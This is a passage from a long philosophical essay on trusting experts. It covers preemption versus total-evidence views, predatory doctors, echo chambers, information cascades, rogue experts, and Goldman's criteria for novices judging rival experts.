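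Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, objects that a client can't give an authority's view extra weight just to make it prevail. The weight should match how trustworthy the authority is, so the client's own view will sometimes prevail. In his example, an authority is 55% confident that a claim is true and a client is 10% confident. The client gives the authority twice as much weight as herself and ends up about 40% confident, so she disbelieves something that the authority weakly believes.

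Whether this is a mistake depends on where her low confidence comes from. If the authority has already considered her evidence, she is counting it twice. But if she has evidence of her own, and good reason to trust it, an authority who is only 55% sure gives her little reason to doubt it.

### Has the expert already considered it?

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann therefore defend preemption without relying on track records. They compare an expert's word to a warning about the lighting in a room. When objects look red, we normally have good reason to think they are red. But if a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance no longer supports that belief, however vivid it is. Philosophers call this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

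In the main example in Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, a pupil called Sara learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that his denial is absurd. But she can work out that Einstein also knew about everyday experience and was far better at judging what it showed. If she adjusts his conclusion in light of her experience, she uses the same evidence a second time, less well than he did. Grundmann concludes that her own evidence is no longer usable on this question.

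This challenges the table's assumption of independence. If an expert has taken everything the client knows into account and judged it correctly, the client's agreement or disagreement adds no information, and the expert's answer is 90% likely to be right either way. Grundmann requires only that experts have considered the relevant kinds of evidence, not that they know every detail of their clients' evidence. This requirement is plausibly met with Einstein and Sara, but less plausibly with a busy doctor and a patient who has lived with an illness for 20 years.

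Grundmann restricts preemption to allow for this. An expert's word does not cancel evidence that the client has reason to think the expert has missed. Nor does it cancel the client's evidence if the client has reason to think that the expert's opinion rests on something outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable conclusion. Even without these exceptions, it cancels only domain-specific evidence, meaning evidence that people assess by the methods of the expert's field. If a doctor examines a brain scan and says that the patient is not in pain, the pain she feels still counts as evidence, because she does not know about it by a medical method.

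### Outrageous claims

Lackey objects that preemption leaves clients unable to reject even absurd claims. If a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, his word replaces all her evidence to the contrary. Zagzebski answers, in the case of the doctor who prescribes thousands of pills, that a sufficiently outrageous claim gives the client reason to stop regarding the source as an authority. Lackey replies that a claim is outrageous only in light of other things the client knows, so a client who rejects it is weighing evidence after all.

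Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because once an authority's view has cancelled a client's evidence, the client can't use that evidence to dismiss the authority. But he thinks clients usually have other resources. Suppose five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and the one who is best at mental arithmetic announces that each owes €450. The others can reject this without trusting their own calculations, because they know that a part can't be larger than the whole. If a television weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, viewers can appeal to physics. A patient who has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour can infer that other doctors don't prescribe that dose.

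He also warns against treating a claim's outrageousness as evidence that it is wrong, because experts often say true things that sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet in studies about 85% of people do not switch. Most of them would be wrong to overrule a mathematician who told them to switch.

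For the same reason, Grundmann rejects Lackey's suggestion that clients should follow an authority unless they are certain that the authority is wrong. Lay people are often certain of false things. With an independent authority who is right 90% of the time, this policy would help only clients who are right more than 90% of the time when they feel certain.

Grundmann argues that preemption lets clients reject six of his eight outrageous claims. The exceptions are the pastor's and the pill-prescribing doctor's, if their clients live in communities with no access to other experts. He accepts that these clients may rationally believe the claims, because rational beliefs can be false. He notes that the high stakes in the doctor's case might require further opinions, but an isolated patient can't get any. This is a large concession, because a sect leader or an abuser can deliberately isolate people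 from anyone who might contradict him.

### The patient who suspects her doctor

The objection is harder to answer in the case of a predatory expert, because the client has some evidence against him and it may well concern his own field. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* sets out Lackey's argument using another of her cases, an American gynaecologist who assaulted patients over 30 years. A patient objects to what the doctor is doing, and he assures her that it is standard practice. As a gynaecologist, he is the expert on whether the procedure is standard. If his word cancels her evidence on that question, she has to set aside the evidence that would expose him.

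Defenders of preemption can't avoid the problem of predatory experts by adopting Jäger's definition and saying that such experts were never authorities. In Grundmann's version, someone is an authority for a client if she has good reason to believe that he is an expert and knows more than she does, and Nassar's patients had excellent reason to believe this about him.

Hexsel offers two replies. One is that, under preemption, clients should adopt what an expert believes, and the doctor does not believe what he is saying. Hexsel concedes that this may look like a technicality, since the patient cannot see what the doctor believes. But if the doctor's conduct has alarmed her before he speaks, she already has reason to doubt his sincerity, and so no reason to think his words express an expert's judgment.

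The other reply covers a doctor who gives his reassurance first. The patient can reason that an honest doctor and an abuser would both say the procedure was standard, so his saying it is no evidence that he is honest. Hexsel summarizes the patient's thought as "But he would say that anyway!" This reasoning takes only an everyday understanding of how people behave, which preemption does not affect.

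Hexsel is right that such a reassurance is worthless as evidence of honesty. But it isn't evidence of dishonesty either, so the patient is left with whatever she thought of the doctor before he spoke. For Nassar's patients, nearly everything outside medicine suggested that they could trust him, including his position, his reputation, the coaches who had referred them and sometimes a parent's presence in the room. Knowing how a doctor properly treats a sports injury might have given them reason to doubt him, but that is medical knowledge.

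Hexsel would let the patient use this knowledge too, once the doctor's word no longer has authority for her. But it is hard to say when that happens. If she only has to realise that a dishonest doctor would say the same thing, then every patient can return to her own medical opinions whenever a doctor defends his own conduct. If she first needs a particular reason to suspect this doctor, and her only reason is that the treatment seems medically wrong, preemption requires her to ignore that reason.

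The worry about double counting also gives a client less reason to set aside her own evidence here. Sara could leave her experience aside because Einstein had honestly taken it into account. A predatory doctor's statement does not reflect an honest assessment, so a patient who uses her own evidence is not counting it twice. In Jäger's terms, preemption makes sense only for authorities who meet the performance condition, and the client has to judge for herself whether they do. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a general tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. Predatory experts make this tension worse, because a client may be unable to assess the expert's honesty without also assessing his advice.

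### Experts as advisers

The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, on which the client weighs the authority's word together with her own reasons. Lackey argues that clients should always treat experts as advisers in this sense. She points to trials, where both sides may call experts and nobody tells the jurors to adopt an expert's conclusion without considering the rest of the evidence. If experts had the authority that preemption gives them, she argues, jurors would be largely superfluous.

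Weighing would not have protected Nassar's patients immediately. His word, backed by his position, would have outweighed a vague sense that something was wrong, just as the authority in the table outweighs a client who disagrees. But weighing lets doubts add up. In the table, the client's own opinion supports her answer by odds of 3 to 2. Six independent signs of that strength, all pointing the same way, would give odds of more than 11 to 1, enough to outweigh an authority whose word gives odds of 9 to 1. A client who discards each sign as it appears, because the expert has already answered the question, will never reach that point. This objection to preemption survives the replies, at least where the signs belong to the expert's own field and the client can't consult anyone else.

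Lackey also expects an adviser to be able to explain and defend what she says, even when it is correct. In one of her cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist knows this only because a competent colleague told her in passing, and she has not seen the test results. Lackey accepts that the oncologist knows the diagnosis, but thinks the oncologist should not simply announce it as an expert, because she could not answer the patient's questions about it.

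Lackey thinks this makes good experts easier to recognise. Clients who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better or is more open-minded. These are merits in an adviser, but looking for them offers little protection against predatory experts, who know enough to explain things convincingly and have a motive to seem kind. One of Nassar's victims told the court that he had been "like a knight in shining armor" to her.

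Some of Lackey's other objections also apply to her own view. She objects that preemption can make the beliefs of cults and white supremacist groups rational, because members judge their leaders by standards the group has taught them. She says weighing avoids this, since beliefs are then only as rational as the evidence for them. But someone who grew up in a closed community may have little evidence from outside it, and could weigh everything carefully and still side with the leader.

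Her worry about what happens when a client loses faith in an authority is harder to dismiss. Grundmann can say that the client's old evidence comes back into use, because preemption never erased it. But a client who has relied on one expert for years may have stopped looking for other evidence and so have none to return to. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann answers ten common challenges to preemption and defends a role for clients' own thinking alongside it. Even on his view, clients should keep checking whether the expert still deserves their trust.

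The total evidence view also has a weakness, because people may weigh evidence badly. The client in the table reaches the right verdict only because she knows she is right 60% of the time. If she believed she was right 95% of the time, she would overrule the authority whenever they disagreed, and would get 60 answers right instead of 90. For such an overconfident client, preemption would be safer as long as the authority was honest.

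## How does trust in false authorities spread?

Most real clients first hear of an expert from somebody else, unlike the client in these examples, who has only her own judgment and the expert's word to go on. Coaches sent gymnasts to Nassar, and Kickl's supporters heard about ivermectin from a politician they already followed. As trust passes from person to person, it can become much stronger than the evidence behind it, sometimes without anyone reasoning badly.

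### Choosing advisers by one's own lights

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can go from bad advisers to worse ones even if nobody sets out to mislead them.

In many fields, outsiders can check experts by their results. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has got the car to start. Few passengers could check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Outsiders can judge almost nothing in particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no such test of its own and no link to a field that has one. In such a field, only people who already have some expertise can tell who else has it. He thinks morality and art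 are likely examples.

A person who wants moral advice therefore has to judge advisers by her own moral views. Suppose she chooses between two advisers by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and their errors are independent of hers. If she is right 60% of the time, she will agree with the good adviser on 56% of questions and with the bad one on 44%, so she will tend to choose the good one. If she is right only 40% of the time, the figures are reversed and she will tend to choose the bad one.

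Now suppose she adopts the bad adviser's views, so that she too is right only 20% of the time. When she next compares two such advisers, she will agree with the bad one on 68% of questions and with the good one on 32%. His advice has made her worse at choosing advisers, but the choice now looks easier to her.

Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A bad adviser may speed it up by recommending like-minded colleagues, but the process doesn't depend on referrals, because the client's own flawed judgment keeps leading her to the wrong people. This can happen even if she is conscientious. Nguyen points out that people can recognise someone better than themselves, for example a friend who explains their intuitions more clearly than they can. This is a sensible test if the intuitions are sound, but a thoroughly selfish person who uses it may settle on Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness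 as a virtue.

Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner used computer models to test what happens when people listen to everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. The approach worked only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true. Since a quack can be as confident as any real expert, listening to everyone offers little protection.

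Nguyen does not count medicine as a cognitive island, because outsiders can test some of its claims. But he allows that a field whose tests are hard to interpret, which he calls a cognitive swamp, may work like an island for a while. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Many patients face the same difficulty. Colds go away whatever people take for them, so someone who takes vitamin C and recovers learns almost nothing about whether it helped. A trial with thousands of patients could settle whether it does, but the patient would have to trust the people who ran it.

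### Following the crowd

People also copy each other's choices without discussing them. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even if everyone is perfectly rational.

Suppose the people of a town decide one after another whether to consult a new healer. The healer is useless, but at the start they think he is equally likely to be good or useless. Each person has a private hint about him, perhaps an impression from a short conversation, and each hint has a 70% chance of being right. Everyone can see what the people before them decided, but not their hints.

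The first person follows her hint, so there is a 30% chance that she goes to the healer. The second person can work out her hint from what she did. If his hint agrees with hers, he does the same as her. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. So if she goes, there is a 65% chance that he goes too, made up of a 30% chance that his hint is favourable and a 35% chance that it is unfavourable but he goes because of the coin toss. The chance that both go is 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5%.

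The third person sees that two people have gone. Even if her own hint is unfavourable, the evidence as a whole makes it 57% likely that the healer is good, so she should go too. But since she would have gone with either hint, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information and copy the people before them.

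| First two people | Chance, if the healer is useless | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 19.5% | Everyone goes |
| Both stay away | 59.5% | Everyone stays away |
| One goes, one doesn't | 21% | The choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh |

Every fresh start has the same odds, so the town's long-run chance of ending up with the useless healer is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. In general, if each hint is right with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong cascade is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

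A thousand people in the healer's waiting room reflect the hints of only the two who started the cascade, though a newcomer may think that so many people can't be wrong. The crowd's choice is right 75% of the time, barely better than a single hint. If the townspeople had told each other their hints, the majority of any nine would have been right 90% of the time, assuming the hints were independent. They would not be independent if all nine people had asked the same chatbot. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since then, points out that people eventually settle on the right choice when they can see each other's evidence as well as their choices.

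A well-informed leader can leave later people worse off. If the first person's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person should always copy her, and so should everyone after him. The whole town then depends on one hint and is wrong 29% of the time. Later people would do better if the first person were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person would then use his own hint and his choice would reveal it.

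Cascades may also occur among doctors. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy as an example, which surgeons performed more or less routinely on millions of children, mostly without need and with no controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national tonsillectomy rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. Doctors copying their neighbours would produce this pattern, but so could doctors having had the same teachers. The model also implies that patients seeking a second opinion may do better not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

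In a real town, people would also hear how the healer's patients got on, which the example leaves out. If he regularly poisoned them, the cascade would soon end. The model fits best where results are slow or hard to interpret, as with most cold remedies.

Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. A single public report against the healer, even one slightly less reliable than a private hint, would make people consult their own hints again. In a version where hints are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance of ending up with the right choice is 81% without public reports. An average of one report per thousand people raises that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

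Trust in false authorities often survives public warnings. Kickl's supporters bought ivermectin although the medicines regulator had warned against it. Imitation alone doesn't explain this, but distrust of the people who issue warnings might. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen describes ordinary echo chambers as groups that actively exclude and discredit outside voices. Members who have learned to see a regulator as corrupt can dismiss its warnings, even in a field where claims can be tested.

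Experiments suggest that people copy each other less than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined 13 laboratory studies of cascades. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own information, they earned only 53% of the possible payoff, little more than if they had chosen at random. The Overcoming Bias blog post *The Wisdom Of Others* quotes his finding that the average player went against a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, though anything better than even odds would have been reason enough. Other economists have objected that his method can find mistakes where there are none.

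Some stubbornness of this kind may help everyone else. If townspeople who faced a tie always trusted their own hint instead of tossing a coin, their choices would reveal more, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to about 16%. Willis (2026) similarly argues in *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* that a community can sometimes learn more if some members cut themselves off from the rest.

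### Obscure sayings and borrowed names

Some false authorities gain followers by being hard to understand. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber notes that listeners normally expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. They will probably dismiss an incomprehensible remark from a stranger as nonsense, but if someone they respect says it, they are more likely to decide that it is too deep for them.

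Suppose a healer tells a patient that her illness is a disturbance in the quantum memory of her cells. She can't make sense of this, but she trusts him, so she takes her difficulty as a sign of how much more he knows. She now respects him more and will be more inclined to find depth in the next thing he says. His other patients admire him too, and their shared admiration reassures each of them that there is something to understand, even if none of them understands it.

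Each of these steps is fairly reasonable. Real experts are often hard to follow, and Hardwig was right to believe in relativity although he couldn't understand it. The difference is that physicists can understand relativity and have tested it. The patient could ask whether anyone can put the healer's claim in plain words and say what would count against it. Sperber's argument is about how people interpret each other, and he doesn't measure how many followers gurus gain by being hard to understand.

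A much simpler method is to use the name of a real expert. In *Identifying fake experts*, Van Eck, Hameleers and van der Goot studied how this works in practice. They started with a database of 2,129 statements that fact-checkers in Belgium and the Netherlands had examined between January 2021 and July 2023, and selected false ones about climate change or Covid-19 that appealed to experts or scientific evidence. They then closely analysed the remaining 33 statements together with the fact-checkers' corrections.

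A few of the experts cited in the statements were dubious professors and doctors, and one was a psychologist passing judgment on vaccines. Most were real experts, but the statements quoted them selectively, took them out of context or attributed to them claims they had not made. One statement used a television interview with Pedro Facon, Belgium's Covid-19 commissioner, as proof that he wanted compulsory vaccination, when he had been explaining why it would be difficult. Another said that ventilators had killed nearly all Covid-19 patients, and cited a genuine research article on a related question that did not support this.

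Readers who checked whether Facon held his post would have found that he did, and would still have been deceived. People who thought he could inform them about Belgian policy were right, so he was not a false authority in Jäger's sense. The false authority was whoever used his name. Readers would have had to watch the interview to find this out.

Van Eck and colleagues chose statements that cited experts or evidence, so we can't use their study to estimate how much misinformation cites experts or evidence. They also say that 33 statements are too few to show which methods are most common.

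### Do people trust the wrong experts, or no experts?

Croce and Marsili argue in *Misplaced trust in expertise* that a loss of trust in experts, which commentators often blame for false beliefs about science, is only part of the explanation. They say many people who believe false things about vaccines agree that experts should settle the matter, but trust the wrong ones.

Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine, and Robert Malone, who did early research on mRNA vaccines, both made unfounded claims about Covid-19 vaccines. Croce and Marsili call such people rogue experts because they are competent in the field but systematically claim more than the evidence supports. In Jäger's terms, they are non-performers.

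An expert can be wrong without being rogue. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars, which later turned out to be an optical illusion. His claim was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell later insisted that the lines were strips of vegetation along irrigation ditches dug by intelligent Martians. Trained astronomers recognised at the time that he had no good grounds for this, so Croce and Marsili count Lowell as a rogue expert and Schiaparelli as an honest one who made a mistake.

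Some writers think rogue experts are more dangerous than people with no expertise, because rogue experts have real degrees, publications and careers. A layperson who checks these will find that they are genuine, and may see other scientists' criticism as an attempt to silence a dissenter.

Croce and Marsili support their argument partly with surveys. In the United States, 76% of adults in 2016 and 77% in 2021 had confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In a survey of several European countries, only 6% of respondents had an unfavourable view of university scientists. Croce and Marsili acknowledge that other research has found growing distrust, particularly about climate change and vaccines. They also say that, in their experience, people who repeat false claims about vaccines often cite figures like Malone.

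This evidence is weaker than it looks. If about three quarters of Americans trust scientists, about a quarter do not, and that quarter could include most of the people with false beliefs about vaccines. Ruling this out would require measuring trust and false beliefs in the same people. Citing Malone also doesn't prove that someone believes a claim because of him, since they may have already believed it and looked for a scientist who agreed.

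Distrust and misplaced trust can also reinforce each other. Someone who suspects that drug companies control mainstream medicine has a reason to listen to a scientist who says he has broken with it. Croce and Marsili point out that when a rogue expert is exposed, people may conclude that experts in general are unreliable. Because a single false belief can come from both distrust and misplaced trust, it may be impossible to count how many come from each.

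### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who has often worked with Sperber, argues that people are not easily fooled. He begins with an evolutionary argument that human communication could only have lasted if listeners checked what others told them. Otherwise, speakers would have exploited listeners until listening no longer benefited them. Mercier argues that people check claims by comparing them with what they already believe, judging the supporting arguments, and considering whether the speaker is competent and means well.

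He also argues that mass persuasion, from propaganda to election advertising, mostly fails unless it tells people what they already think or want to hear. On this view, false authorities mainly provide justifications for what people are already inclined to believe. Doctors bled their patients for centuries and cited the ancient physician Galen, but people in many unconnected cultures bled the sick without having heard of him. The idea that something bad inside the body has to come out seems to appeal to people even without an authority's backing, so Galen's influence may explain less of the practice than doctors supposed.

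Mercier thinks people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that fit this view. In the first, 500 people in Chennai earned money by guessing how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In some rounds they drew two sets of balls themselves, and in others a partner drew one of the sets and could tell them about it. Partners shared the earnings, so neither had any reason to lie. Even so, people adjusted their guesses 54% less in response to their partner's draws than to their own.

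The gap remained when the experimenter told participants exactly what their partner had drawn, so poor communication did not cause it. In a second experiment, participants sat next to their partner and watched the balls come out, but still gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own. In an online version with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, the gap was 17%. Most participants didn't notice that they were doing this. The 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws alike still gave their partner's 15% less weight.

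However, the partners were equals, so these experiments don't show that people give too little weight to someone they regard as an expert. When online participants no longer had to click a button to produce their own draws, the gap shrank to 4%, which could be due to chance. People seem to give extra weight to information they made some effort to get. A quack who tells his followers to do their own research, or to try the remedy and see, may be taking advantage of this.

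Vigilance also doesn't help much when people have nothing useful to check. The townspeople in the cascade weigh all their evidence correctly, and in a quarter of cases they still end up with a useless healer. The client on a cognitive island checks every adviser against her own beliefs, as Mercier says people do, and this leads her astray. Both mechanisms can trap people who reason well. By contrast, a guru's admirers could have asked for a plain explanation, and the readers who believed the story about Facon could have looked up the interview. But nobody has time to check everything they hear, so careful people will sometimes be fooled in these ways too. Rogue experts are harder to guard against, since their credentials, the obvious thing to check, count in their favour.

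Mercier's account and Croce and Marsili's differ on who will change their mind. Researchers could test this by asking people what they think about an unfamiliar treatment, then randomly showing some of them a false claim from a well-qualified scientist and others the same claim with no named source. If the scientist's name persuades people who had no opinion before, misplaced trust is producing false beliefs. If it persuades only people who already leaned that way, the scientist is mostly giving them an excuse to believe the claim.

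Existing experiments come close to this, but their results are mixed. As van Eck and colleagues report, one study found that warning people about fake experts protected them from misinformation about climate change. When other researchers repeated it in Germany, the warning made no clear difference, possibly because the misinformation itself had no significant effect. The German result fits Mercier's view, though most people have already made up their minds about climate change.

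It would also help to know how people act when a mistake could harm them. Mercier thinks that many strange beliefs have little effect on behaviour, because people who profess them don't rely on them when it matters. Kickl was speaking to people who already opposed vaccination, so Mercier could say that Kickl told them what they wanted to hear. But those who took ivermectin were relying on his advice, because they didn't need to take it if they only wanted an excuse to refuse the vaccine.

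## Can a layperson, or a test, tell a real expert from a pretender?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Alvin Goldman gave the question its modern form in *Experts* (2001). Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust his own enough to judge the experts by it. Most Austrians who followed the parliamentary debate on ivermectin were in this position.

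Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice could use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks all of them can help, but quacks, charlatans and predatory experts can get past every one, often in different ways.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice does. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so a novice can rarely judge them directly, but may still be able to judge how the experts answer each other. If one expert answers everything the other says, and the other never answers back, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. Someone who heard Saxinger say that an effective dose of ivermectin would damage the liver could notice whether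 anybody replied, without knowing whether the claim was true.

A novice can only count replies that sound like answers. A charlatan can make up such replies on the spot. A quack may answer fluently because he has spent years defending a single idea, while a researcher who has never heard it needs a day in the library to answer it. A predatory expert knows the real arguments and can use them. Goldman is wary of speed and polish for similar reasons, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a market for it, as among expert witnesses.

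### Counting supporters

A novice could also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's objection is that supporters may be copying one another. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose the guru, X, believes a claim H, and a follower, Y, believes it too. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

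A blind follower is certain to adopt the guru's opinion whether it is true or false, so his agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand others like him. The same is true of someone who adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, if he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that copied opinions can still count. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains the argument in terms of "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who the experts are. If people with this ability believe one source over another, their choice is evidence about the source, even if they have never looked into the claim.

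Suppose a doctor is equally likely to be good or useless. Good doctors are right 90% of the time and useless ones 50%, so if a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, her word makes it 70% likely. A pharmacist who can tell good doctors from useless ones 80% of the time then decides to trust her. This makes it 80% likely that she is good, and therefore 82% likely that the claim is true. A second pharmacist who independently reached the same judgment would raise this to about 88%. But no number of pharmacists could raise it above 90%, because they are judging the doctor and not the claim.

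The pharmacist satisfies Goldman's inequality. He is more likely to follow the doctor when she is right, because she is then more likely to be a good doctor. The example shows that someone can add evidence without checking anything about the claim itself. Many of the people Goldman might dismiss as followers could add evidence in the same way.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a test for both kinds of follower, which is whether you could have predicted the agreement. If you know beforehand that Y will agree with X whatever X says, you learn nothing from hearing Y agree. The pharmacist's agreement is informative because he might have decided that the doctor was useless. If you already knew that he approved of her, his agreement on this claim would add nothing more.

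This test also catches agreement between people who have never met. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts, and one woman judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chick is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method and so were bound to agree. Doctors who learned the same rule from the same textbook may sometimes be in a similar position.

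How much weight a large group of supporters deserves therefore depends on who is in it. Climate scientists can judge one another's competence, so Coady thinks laypeople should give weight to the majority view among them, even if most of them rely on a few colleagues' work. A quack's patients can't judge medical competence, and if they chose him by mistaken standards, as people do in a runaway echo chamber, their support may count against him. A charlatan can invent supporters or use the names of real experts. The colleagues who sent patients to Nassar were well qualified to judge his medical knowledge, and may have been right about it.

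Goldman also thinks that a novice learns little from counting the experts on each side when they divide fairly evenly. The smaller group may be more reliable, or its members may have worked more independently, and a novice will seldom know. He would not advise anyone to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists just because the creationists outnumbered the biologists.

### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, in which established experts vouch for someone's training. Checking credentials is the easiest way to catch people who have none. Satta argues that this check would have been enough to exclude two prosecution witnesses in the Weeks trial, the psychologist and the orthopaedic surgeon. He uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's ranking, which rises from laypeople to scientists in other fields, people trained in the field, active researchers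 and the field's leaders. By this ranking, both witnesses were only scientists from other fields, while the defence's specialist was at least an active researcher.

The prosecution also called Mark Dowell, an infectious disease physician, who said that the chance of transmitting HIV by spitting was low but "certainly not zero". Nothing in the trial record indicates that he had done research on HIV. The defence's specialist, who had done such research, said that the virus in saliva is inactive. Satta accepts that laypeople may miss such a small gap in expertise. He adds that jurors could learn from the prosecution's choice of witnesses, since a lawyer who asks an orthopaedic surgeon about HIV may have failed to find an HIV specialist willing to say the same thing. The jury convicted after hearing about all these credentials.

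A charlatan can forge credentials, as Bourgoin did when he claimed to have trained with the FBI. A quack may have real ones from another field, as Pauling did, or from an organisation whose members share his mistake. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that the mental health professions give out plenty of credentials although their members' expertise is very much in doubt. Predatory experts usually have genuine credentials, so checking credentials doesn't protect people from them.

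### Interests and bias

Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, and nothing else distinguishes them, a novice should trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

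Some of that gap may be innocent, because companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even then, a novice who read only company-sponsored studies would think new drugs in general are better than they are.

Information about financial interests is often easy to find, and it would expose some charlatans. It is much less useful against a sincere quack who charges nothing, and a predatory expert's motive will not appear in any declaration of interests. Looking for bias can also help pretenders answer their critics. For example, a vitamin salesman can correctly point out that drug companies fund a great deal of medical research. Like Guerrero, Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares.

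### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use one, a novice needs to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a statement only experts can assess (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that she knows something other people don't, even if he has no idea how she does it.

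The same goes for repairs and some medical treatments. There are thousands of possible medicines, so a doctor who regularly picks one that works is probably not guessing. Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, the novice can reasonably expect similar ability from people those experts have trained or recommended.

But clients usually see only part of a record. Suppose 1,024 people each predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all ten right, and that person is the most likely to find clients. A charlatan can produce the same effect deliberately by making many predictions and advertising only the successes, and a quack may do so by accident because he notices mainly his successes. A predatory expert may have fully earned an excellent record. Goldman also concedes that a juror has no chance to look up the records of rival witnesses, and he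 calls his own conclusions mixed.

### Doubts about the whole approach

Some philosophers are less hopeful. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that credentials, track records, confidence and similar signs are not enough for the public to tell experts from charlatans. He thinks these signs work reasonably well for finding an accountant or a carpenter, but become less reliable as the stakes rise. People's politics also affect how they interpret the signs. In one study he cites, British consumers made fairly sensible estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government considered it safe.

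Watson advises suspending judgment when experts in the same field disagree. His example is a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15, which the American public health agency recommended and the British vaccination committee at first did not. This is reasonable advice about what to believe, but parents still had to decide whether to vaccinate. And if laypeople can't tell experts from charlatans, they also can't tell a real dispute between experts from one that a charlatan has started. A charlatan could then stop people from taking a vaccine by getting them to suspend judgment, even if they don't believe him.

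Watson also suggests, more usefully, building a relationship with an expert in a neighbouring field, who can judge the specialist better than a layperson can. A family doctor, for example, can't do a heart surgeon's job but is likely to notice if the surgeon's advice makes no sense. The patient still has to choose the family doctor, but can base that choice on years of small problems whose outcomes are easy to see.

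Arnon Keren raises a different difficulty in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*. Expertise covers a field, but authority concerns a particular question and depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. A cardiologist may have excellent reasons for most of her beliefs about the heart and poor ones for her belief about a new drug. Her credentials and general record would look the same if her reasons for that belief were good. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) goes further and questions whether novices can reliably reach a better justified view by assessing the people who testify.

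### Calibration and the Brier score

A tester with a complete record could avoid some of these problems. Forecasters are the obvious people to test, because everyone eventually finds out what happened. But if a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves her wrong, so a tester has to look at many forecasts together.

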